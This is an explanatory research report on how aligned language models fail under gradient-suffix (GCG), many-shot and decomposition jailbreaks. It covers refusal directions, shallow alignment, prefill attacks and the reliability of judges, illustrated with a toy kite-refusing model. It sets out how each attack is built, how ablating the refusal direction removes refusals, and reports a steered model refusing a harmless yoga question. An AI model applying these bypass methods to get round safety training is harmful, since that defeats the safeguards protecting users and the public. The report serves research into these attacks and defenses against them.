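# Gradient-suffix, many-shot and decomposition jailbreaks: how aligned language models fail under each

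## The three attacks and the places where a safeguard can fail

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that make chat assistants train such a model further to follow instructions but refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or abuse. The result is an *aligned model*, in the narrow sense used in this field. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a set of inputs, that gets an aligned model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse.

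Researchers and hobbyists have found many jailbreaks, and this report compares three families that work in different ways. In a gradient-suffix attack, the attacker adds a string found by an algorithm, usually unreadable, to the end of the request. In a many-shot attack, the attacker puts a very long series of invented conversations before the request. In a decomposition attack, the attacker asks for pieces of the request and never makes the request itself.

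Real forbidden requests make bad teaching examples, so this example uses a hypothetical chat model trained to refuse any help with making paper kites. It is otherwise ordinary and answers questions about wood, string and wind.

### From a question to a reply

The model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. In the notation of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the probability of a reply of $H$ tokens after a prompt of $n$ tokens is

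$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1}).$$

Every token of the reply depends on all the earlier tokens, including the reply's own first words. A reply that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" probably won't.

Each token gets a vector, and the model's layers add to it in turn (Llama-3.1-8B, a small model widely used in research, has 32 layers). The running total is the *residual stream*. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one, and a feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. Attention can't use later positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model computes the next token from the vector there.

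Chat software wraps the user's message in fixed tokens before the model sees it, so the last position holds one of these tokens rather than anything the user typed. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) prints one such wrapper around a question about how to play soccer: a line that tells the model it is a helpful assistant, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The user controls only the question. The *chat-template tokens* between the message and the reply are the same whatever the user asks, so any difference in the vectors at those positions must have come from earlier in the prompt. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the vectors at the assistant's opening marker separate harmful from harmless material far more cleanly than the vector at the last token the model has written.

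For an ordinary chat model, then, the choice between refusing and complying has to happen about here, before the first word of the reply. In reasoning models it can happen later, because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled up to five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five answers from each chain, in four open models. Fixing the chain removed much of the variation in whether a model refused, which means that the chain partly determines the outcome. Much of the research on how jailbreaks work inside a model concerns older, simpler chat models, and it may not fully apply to reasoning models.

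### What refusal training changes

Developers teach refusal by showing the model good replies to imitate and then by rewarding the replies that people, or other models, prefer. Nothing in that recipe says how the model should come to refuse, and Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it often takes a short cut. They took harmful questions $x$ with harmful answers $y$ and compared the aligned model with the base model it came from, at each position $k$ of the answer:

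$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

This quantity is zero where the aligned and base models assign the same probabilities to the next token, and it grows as their predictions diverge. In the Llama and Gemma models tested, it was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Further into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were close to the base model's.

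A second experiment shows why such a small change can make a model appear safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced the base model, which had no refusal training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so training only had to make the opening likely.

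Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training data. People rarely write examples in which the assistant starts to comply and then stops, and the reward stage scores the model's own replies, which by then already open with a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, so the model learns little from the later tokens. When a reply began with the first few tokens of a harmful answer instead of a refusal, the aligned models' rate of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%.

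That depends on the training method, though, and developers can train differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppresses unsafe text well into the reply. Between positions 20 and 100, its suppression measure averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training.

### Three ways around a refusal

Zou and colleagues introduced *greedy coordinate gradient*, or GCG, in 2023. The attack leaves the request unchanged and adds an *adversarial suffix* after it. A search that uses the model's gradients (how much its output would shift with a change to each token) finds a suffix that makes the reply likely to open by agreeing. The toy assistant receives the plain question about making a kite, followed by text that looks like noise, and if the attack works, it begins "Sure, here is how to make a kite". The search targets only that opening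 and relies on the model to continue from there.

A *many-shot jailbreak* fills a prompt with demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour and requires no search. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with hundreds of demonstrations and found that the attack's effectiveness followed a power law in the number of demonstrations. In the toy version, a long prompt would show an assistant explaining one banned paper toy after another in invented exchanges, then end with the kite question. The attack changes the evidence in the prompt about how the assistant in this text behaves, without altering the training that produced the model's refusals.

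In a *decomposition attack*, the attacker never mentions the kite. They ask in one conversation which light wood bends without snapping, in another how to tie two crossed sticks so that they stay square, and in a third why a tail steadies an object in moving air. The assistant answers each question correctly and within its rules, and the attacker combines the answers outside the model to make the kite. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) showed that this also works with two models. A capable aligned model does the hard but innocent parts, and a weaker model without safeguards does the easy but malicious ones.

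The attacker needs different things in each case.

| | Adversarial suffix (GCG) | Many-shot jailbreak | Decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, of the target or of a stand-in | No | Not the target's |
| Messages to the target | One, after the search | One, very long | Several |
| Other needs | Computing power for the search | A long context window and many invented dialogues | Usually a helper model to split the task and combine the answers |
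| Forbidden request in the input? | Yes, unchanged | Yes, at the end | No |

The gradient attack in the first row requires a model's weights, but not necessarily the target's. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on small open models, then tried them on commercial models they could reach only through a chat window. This *transfer* succeeded in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in 2.1% on Claude. Those models are long out of date, but such a wide gap between developers still needs an explanation.

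In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has ordinary access to a strong, guarded model and locally runs a weak, unguarded one, the helper in the third column. The attacker needs both because the weak model could not do the whole task and the strong one would refuse it. The researchers argue that a defender has to track the same user's earlier queries, because each query looks benign alone.

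Security specialists commonly sort attacks by what the attacker has and knows. The US standards agency NIST includes both in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Sorting attacks this way helps identify who could mount one but does little to explain why it works.

### Why a refusal fails to appear

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first influential answer to that question, proposing two causes that arise in training. The first is *competing objectives*. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. The second is *mismatched generalization*. The model learns its general abilities from a vast and varied body of text but its refusals from a much narrower one, so it can understand some inputs that its safety training never covered. The paper's clearest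 example is text in an unusual encoding.

Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design attacks, which succeeded on over 96% of their test prompts against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They concluded that scale alone would not help, because the first problem comes from the training objective and a bigger model has more abilities for safety training to miss. Later papers kept their terms. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the second cause again and reports support for it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the pair as a prominent hypothesis and offers its own classification, based on the domains of language that training covers.

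Both causes are too broad to explain what happened between a particular question and its reply. To explain that, it helps to ask where the safeguard failed, and there are four possible places.

1. The model does not represent the request as harmful.
2. It does represent the request as harmful, but refusal does not follow.
3. Refusal begins, in the model's internal activity or in the reply itself, and something overrides it.
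4. No single input is harmful, so the model has nothing to refuse.

This list is a way to organise the discussion, not an established taxonomy. The field already has several taxonomies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one with four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms for single-message attacks alone. A single attack can work at two of the four places listed here, or at different places in different models.

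There is decent evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate events inside a model, so it is useful to distinguish the first place from the second. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports two distinct directions in the model's internal activity. Pushing the activity along one made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the other tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of the request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites cases in which a model complies despite acknowledging the risk in its own written reasoning, a clear example of failure at the second place.

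In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals during successful jailbreaks of three other kinds, none of them a suffix, many-shot or decomposition attack. In Llama-3.1-8B, giving the model a persona left the harm signal in place but lowered the refusal signal (second place). Disguising the request as a programming task lowered both (first place). Rewording the request lowered the harm signal but raised the refusal signal, and the model still complied, which doesn't fit the list well. Under the persona and rewording attacks, both signals came back strongly once the reply had begun, but Chua and colleagues interpret this as too late to change the answer. The experiment shows that a safeguard can fail at one place while still working at another, but it doesn't show that low signals caused the jailbreaks.

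Safeguards in reasoning models can also fail at the third place, but in a different form. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes poorly aligned reasoning models in which an internal score for refusal drops sharply in the last few tokens of the reasoning, just before the answer starts. Better aligned models showed little or no drop.

The fourth place is easy to confuse with the first because the model sees no harm in either, but in the first the message does contain harm. A careful person would spot the kite in the kite question even with noise after it, but would answer the question about bendy wood. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) draws the same distinction for monitoring software, between harm that one message carries by itself and harm that exists only in context. A model with flawless refusal training could still fail at the fourth place, though "fail" may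 not be the right word.

Decomposition belongs at the fourth place more or less by construction, but placing the other two attacks requires measurements inside the model. The GCG search selects suffixes that make an agreeable opening more likely, whether they do so by hiding the harm or by blocking the refusal. A long run of compliant dialogues might make the kite look permitted, or it might make compliance the obvious next line even though the kite still looks forbidden.

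### Deciding whether an attack worked

Everything above assumes that someone can tell when a jailbreak has succeeded. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a *judge* as a function $J$ that takes a response and the original harmful prompt and returns 1 or 0. They distinguish $J$, which people measure, from the success criterion $s$, the verdict an ideal assessor would give, which is what people care about.

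"Attempt" is also ambiguous. Many studies allow several tries at each request and count it as broken if any try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $p=0.01$, where 90 tries raise the success rate to about 60% without any improvement in the attack.

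Judges come in a few kinds. Besides human readers, there are:

- *Keyword matching*, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.
- *Trained classifiers*, which score a reply for harmful content or for a specified harmful behaviour.
- *Prompted models*, where a general-purpose language model reads the exchange and gives a verdict.
- *Rubrics*, where a model scores several things separately and a formula combines them.

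The best-known rubric is StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. As Nguyen and colleagues write it out, with $r=1$ for a refusal and specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ each rated from 1 to 5 (this $s$ is a rating, not the criterion above), the score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does a compliant reply that is as vague and unconvincing as possible.

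The choice of judge greatly changes the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models and judged the results by keywords, by a classifier and by a model following the StrongREJECT rubric. GCG succeeded 34%, 4% or 18% of the time on Llama 2, depending on the judge, and 90%, 36% or 34% of the time on Vicuna, another open model. The gap was widest for an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, which scored 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by the rubric. When they read Vicuna's 50 final replies, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

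In those 31 cases, the attack failed rather than the model. Suppose the toy assistant does not refuse a jailbreak prompt. If it explains how to make a kite, the safeguard has failed. But it may instead produce nonsense, restate the question, or announce "Sure, here is how to make a kite!" and then only advise the user to gather materials and assemble them. Keyword matching counts all of these replies as successful attacks. Wei and colleagues labeled replies "unclear" if they were off topic or showed no understanding of the prompt, but chose not to grade the quality of the rest because they were studying whether refusal could be bypassed. Souly and colleagues did grade quality, and found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so the same attack can bypass refusal and make the answer worse.

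The opposite mistake is to credit the safeguard whenever the model produces nothing harmful. Maple and colleagues found three large models that gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They could not tell whether these models had detected the attacks or had failed to understand the disguised requests, and only detection would show robustness. Testing harmful requests without an attack is also useful because a model may answer some of them anyway. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna answered 24% of the harmful requests without any attack, by the rubric's count, so some of any attack's measured success on Vicuna is not due to the attack.

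Better judges exist, but they have limits. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 replies, some of them produced using GCG. The best was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the humans 92.3% of the time, and the StrongREJECT rubric agreed 89.5% of the time. JADES's makers also built that set of replies, though JADES came first on a second set too. The panel of models used by Maple and colleagues did worse, passing 16.4% of the harmful replies as safe and flagging 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. That second figure cannot hold for the benchmark's own results, because the panel reported only 18.65% of all replies under attack as unsafe, and a judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies would have reported more. Presumably the replies used to check the panel were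 harder to judge than the rest.

This scheme doesn't work for decomposition, because $J$ takes a single response and a single harmful prompt. Each reply about wood, knots or tails is harmless, so a judge that reads them separately will report a success rate of zero even when together they let the attacker build the kite. The judge has to score the assembled result. It also has to account for what the weak helper model could do alone, which Brown and colleagues do by subtracting that model's own success rate from the attack's.

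## How refusal is represented inside a model

A jailbroken model's reply does not show whether the model failed to recognise a forbidden request or recognised it and answered anyway. To find out, researchers examine the model's residual stream, usually at the last few token positions before the reply begins.

### The refusal direction

The vector at each position is a list of several thousand numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. If a model represents some property of its input, the points for inputs with that property often lie to one side of the points for inputs without it. Subtracting the average of the points without the property from the average of the points with it gives the direction from the first group to the second.

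Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this to refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the vector $x$ at every layer and at every chat-template position after the instruction. For one layer and one position, the two averages and their difference are

$$\mu=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}x(t),\qquad \nu=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}x(t),\qquad r=\mu-\nu.$$

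Dividing $r$ by its length gives a vector of length one, $\hat r=r/\lVert r\rVert$. The *projection* of any vector $x$ onto $\hat r$ is the number $\hat r^{\top}x$, which measures how far $x$ extends in that direction.

This produces one candidate for each combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that did most to prevent refusal when they removed it and to cause refusal when they added it, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. That candidate is the model's *refusal direction*. Researchers still use the method, though the details vary. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures activations at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B, and it averages over refused and answered prompts instead of harmful and harmless ones.

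An example with two dimensions and invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the toy assistant that refuses to help with kites produces these vectors for four questions:

| Question | Vector | Projection onto $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a diamond kite (forbidden) | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| How to make a box kite (forbidden) | (3, 6) | 6.6 |
| Which string is strongest (allowed) | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
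| How to measure wind speed (allowed) | (0, 2) | 1.6 |

The forbidden questions average (4, 5) and the allowed ones average (1, 1), so $r=(3,4)$. Its length is 5, so $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. The diamond kite's projection is $0.6\times5+0.8\times4=6.2$, close to the forbidden average of 6.4 and far from the allowed average of 1.4. If a jailbreak prompt moved the diamond kite's vector to (5, 0), the projection would drop to 3.0, and a researcher would report that the attack had lowered the refusal signal.

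The direction is also a tool for changing the model. An experimenter can add it to a vector or remove it:

$$x'=x+r\quad\text{(addition)},\qquad x'=x-\hat r\hat r^{\top}x\quad\text{(removal)}.$$

Adding $r$ to the string question moves it from (2, 0) to (5, 4), the same point as the diamond kite. Removing the direction from the diamond kite leaves (1.28, −0.96), whose projection onto $\hat r$ is zero. Everything at right angles to $\hat r$ is unchanged, so the model should keep most of what else it represents about the question.

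Arditi and colleagues tried both operations on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without either change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction everywhere made them refuse far less and write unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

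Removal did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) can still reduce a model's compliance with harmful requests after the direction is removed. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and 22.6% when it had its default one, which tells it to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model had lost its trained refusal but could still follow a written instruction.

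A single direction captures refusal well in some models and poorly in others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger et al. (2025) identified several directions that drive refusal independently. One direction can still be useful, however. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad et al., 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks some capability. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much.

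### Reading a signal and changing it

A projection cannot show that the model uses the property being measured. The same is true of any other *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's internal vectors.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) reports that a direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests separated the two classes almost perfectly in 12 models. The average AUROC was 0.982, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some were base models with no refusal training, and others had had their refusal removed, so information about harm can be present in a model that does not refuse.

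To test whether a signal affects a model's output, an experimenter has to change the signal and observe the result. *Steering* adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activity, as Arditi and colleagues did. *Activation patching* copies activity from one run into another. For example, an experimenter might copy activity from a run that ended in refusal into one that ended in compliance. If refusal returns, the copied activity probably helps to cause it.

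Restoring refusal by changing a model's internal vectors may not show that the new vector carried information about harm, because any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tried to restore refusal in a model that an attack had made compliant by replacing the vector at the start of the reply with the average vector from harmful prompts. Refusal returned every time, but it also returned every time with the average vector from harmless prompts, so the patch had only disrupted the text the model was producing. Experiments of this kind need a control that disturbs the model equally but carries the wrong information.

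### Recognising harm without refusing

The models that Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of request could therefore reflect harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, with no jailbreak involved.

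The researchers took readings from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last chat-template token after it. The model has access to the whole instruction at both positions, but it refused harmful instructions much less often when the researchers left out the chat-template tokens that follow the instruction.

At each position, they found the centres of two ordinary groups, the harmful requests the model refused and the harmless ones it answered. Then they checked which centre the exceptions were closer to.

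| Exception | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last chat-template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The vectors therefore group by harm at the end of the instruction, and by what the model is about to do at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues note that the second column could have another explanation. The model might misjudge the harmfulness of these requests by the time it reaches the last template token, so the vectors there would still track harm, but inaccurately.

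Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the vectors at the last instruction token and a refusal direction from those at the last chat-template token. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Steering along either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish them.

The *reply inversion* test could. The researchers described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. This reverses the usual link, because the agreeable word now goes with harmful requests and the negative word with harmless ones. The results were as follows:

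- For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model's normal answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".
- For a harmful request, the normal answer was "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed it to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

The last result is the strongest evidence that the refusal direction does not make requests look more harmful to the model. If it did, adding it to a harmful request should have left the answer at "Certainly", but the model wrongly answered "No". This also makes the cake result weaker evidence, because a general push towards negative words would produce "No" there too, whatever the model represented about cakes. When a reader questioned whether this counted as refusal, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may elicit refusal words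 directly instead of a true decision to decline.

The low cosine similarity deserves more caution. Kwon found a similar value, about 0.1, in his own models and at first concluded that refusal depended on a feature separate from harm. He withdrew that claim after finding that harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, had inflated the difference. His model refused 59% of such questions, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless ones. Removing the alarming words from harmful requests left refusal at 100%. Zhao and colleagues' grouping experiment also relies partly on harmless requests that models refuse. Reply inversion is stronger evidence because it compares the effects of changing each direction.

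Zhao and colleagues also scored several kinds of jailbreak prompts by their distances from the same groups. The refusal scores were low overall, but the harmfulness scores stayed high for some kinds. This puts those attacks at the second place of failure, where the model represents the harm but does not refuse. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also hardly changed the harmfulness signal.

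Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector called *Latent Guard*. It classifies a request as harmful or harmless by checking which group the model's own vector for the request is closer to, regardless of whether the model refuses. Across different jailbreak methods, it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to spot unsafe text. On prompts that used persuasion against Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

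Missing a quarter of those prompts is still a high failure rate for a safeguard. The method also depends on the harm signal remaining intact during the attack, so it would probably perform poorly on requests disguised as programming tasks, which lowered both signals in Chua and colleagues' experiments.

### The first words of a reply

A refusal signal at the end of the prompt takes effect through the words that follow. When training changes mainly the first few of those words, Qi and colleagues call the result *shallow safety alignment*, and an extreme case shows why it is fragile. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to request $x$, and split it into its first token $h_1$ and the rest:

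$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Suppose training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives the harmful answer by itself and would pass any test that only asks for it. But if something else supplies $h_1$, the model completes the answer with probability 1.

Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by making the alignment deeper. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which a reply begins a harmful answer, then stops and refuses, along with ordinary examples to keep the model useful. They then compared the retrained model with the original.

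| Attack | Success rate, original model | Success rate, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. Its answers beat another model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original. The training nearly eliminated the weakness it targeted but only halved the success of GCG, so adversarial suffixes probably exploit more than shallow alignment.

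The researchers also tried protecting the first five tokens of a model's replies during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples normally removes a model's refusals, and afterwards Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time. The rate was 4.6% when the researchers kept its predictions for the first five tokens close to the original and constrained the later tokens only weakly, so much of that model's safety did depend on those first five tokens.

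In a *prefill attack*, the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply. Kwon used this attack to study where refusal fails, mostly in models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with some checks at 7 and 14 billion. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an agreeable opening cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A harm probe at the last prompt token averaged 0.975 on the harmful requests that the model now answered, 0.966 on harmful requests it refused, and 0.055 on harmless ones.

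Kwon points out that part of that result was inevitable, because nothing added to the reply can change the vectors in the prompt. He did learn that the model complied even though its harm signal was strong.

He then added the harm direction back at different points in the reply to see where it could restore refusal. He studied only the supplied opening and the 18 tokens after it.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Replies that became refusals |
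|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half (the opening and about 7 more tokens) | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First token only | 9% |

Refusal could therefore be recovered for slightly longer than one token, and then hardly at all. Some of the effect came from simply disturbing the model, since in a similar test the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases and random directions of the same size did so in 14%. Kwon got better results with a richer intervention, taking the average difference between the model's internal state when it refused and its state under attack, and adding that difference over the first half. This restored refusal in 74% of new cases, compared with none for a random vector of equal size.

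These results also show that a direction that works well as a probe can still be a poor way to control the model. When Kwon added the harm direction everywhere, including in the prompt, the best setting brought refusal of harmful requests back to 83%, but the model also refused 40% of harmless ones.

A few supplied opening words might make a model comply by suppressing its safeguard, or the model might simply be continuing the text. Kwon blocked attention from the early reply tokens back to the supplied opening. In the aligned model, refusal rose from 3% to 24%. In the base model, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Because the base model had no safeguard to suppress, the opening must work largely through ordinary continuation. Refusal training also had an effect, since when blocking attention made compliance less likely,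 the aligned model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

Kwon concludes that refusal is computed in the reply, not in the prompt. But his experiments show only how far into a reply a model can still switch to refusing after someone else has chosen its first words. The results of Arditi and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that chooses its own first word may already have computed, at the chat-template tokens, whether to refuse.

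*Any-Depth Alignment* describes inserting the assistant's opening marker partway through a reply and reading the model's internal vectors at that point. These vectors separated harmful from harmless material more cleanly the later the marker was inserted. A shallowly aligned model can therefore contain a clear signal late in a reply that the text is harmful, even though it has had little training in how to respond to that signal.

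A prefill attack doesn't change the prompt's vectors, so a monitor that reads them gives the same result with or without the attack. Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request in his test set and no ordinary harmless ones, but its average score for harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.49 on a differently phrased collection. Adversarial suffixes and many-shot dialogues are harder to monitor this way because they change the prompt and may also change the harm signal.

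## Gradient-based suffix search

A prefill attack works only where the attacker can write the start of the model's reply, and most chat services don't allow that. An adversarial suffix gets around this limit by making the model likely to produce the agreeable opening itself.

### How the search works

The GCG search needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues fix a target opening $x^\star$ of $H$ tokens, which for the toy assistant would be "Sure, here is how to make a kite", and measure how unlikely the model is to begin with it:

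$$\mathcal L(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}).$$

This *loss* is zero when the model is certain to open with the target and rises as the target becomes less likely. The search can change only the suffix.

The target repeats the request because a suffix could make a bare "Sure" likely without getting the model to answer the request. For example, a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely, but the model would then tell a joke.

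Lowering the loss is hard because text comes in whole tokens, which can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Testing every possible replacement at every position of the suffix would take far too many model runs for a single change, because the vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens.

GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist. Inside the software, a token is a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry per vocabulary item, all zeros except for a 1 at the token's own place. The arithmetic that follows would work just as well on fractions, so calculus can give a slope $g_v$ for every entry $v$, even though a mixture of tokens never occurs in real text. The estimated loss after replacing token $u$ with token $v$ is

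$$\mathcal L(v)\approx\mathcal L(u)+g_v-g_u.$$

One backward pass through the model gives these slopes for every token at every position of the suffix. The estimates are rough because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a whole token is a large one. GCG therefore runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps to compute their exact losses, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new suffix.

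Suppose the toy assistant has a vocabulary of four tokens, "leaf", "brick", "cloud" and "spoon", and the suffix is the single token "leaf". The target opening has a probability of 1%, so the loss is 4.6. The invented numbers below show one step.

| Replace "leaf" with | Change estimated from the gradient | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | −3.0 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
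| cloud | −2.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 10% |
| spoon | +1.0 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 15% |

A shortlist of two contains "brick" and "cloud". "Brick" has the better gradient estimate, but the exact check shows that it hardly helps, so the search picks "cloud". The best swap was "spoon", which the search never tested because its estimate was too low. The exact check can correct the gradient's mistakes only among shortlisted candidates. "Spoon" may make the shortlist at the next step, when the slopes will be different.

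Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is *greedy* because it takes the best swap available at each step without planning ahead. Each position in the suffix is a *coordinate*, and the *gradient* is used to choose candidate swaps. An older method, AutoPrompt, is nearly the same but picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna output exact harmful strings, this difference raised the success rate from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG.

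GCG may depend less on the gradient than its name suggests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the paper compared the normal search with an otherwise identical one that proposed random swaps. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. At least in that setting, most of the attack's success seems to have come from testing candidates exactly and keeping the best one.

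### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on harmful instructions and counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes took human judgment to decide. With a separate suffix for each instruction, the attack succeeded on 99 of 100 instructions for Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna was an easy target, and later tests by Nguyen and colleagues found that it answered many harmful requests without any attack.

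One suffix could also work on many requests. The researchers fitted a single suffix to 25 instructions at once, then tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of them for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2, so its effect inside Llama 2 can't have depended much on the details of the request.

The transfer results attracted the most attention. The paper's introduction reports success rates of 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 (a Google model), and 2.1% for Claude, but the detailed results are less uniform.

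| Model | No suffix | One suffix | At least one of several suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
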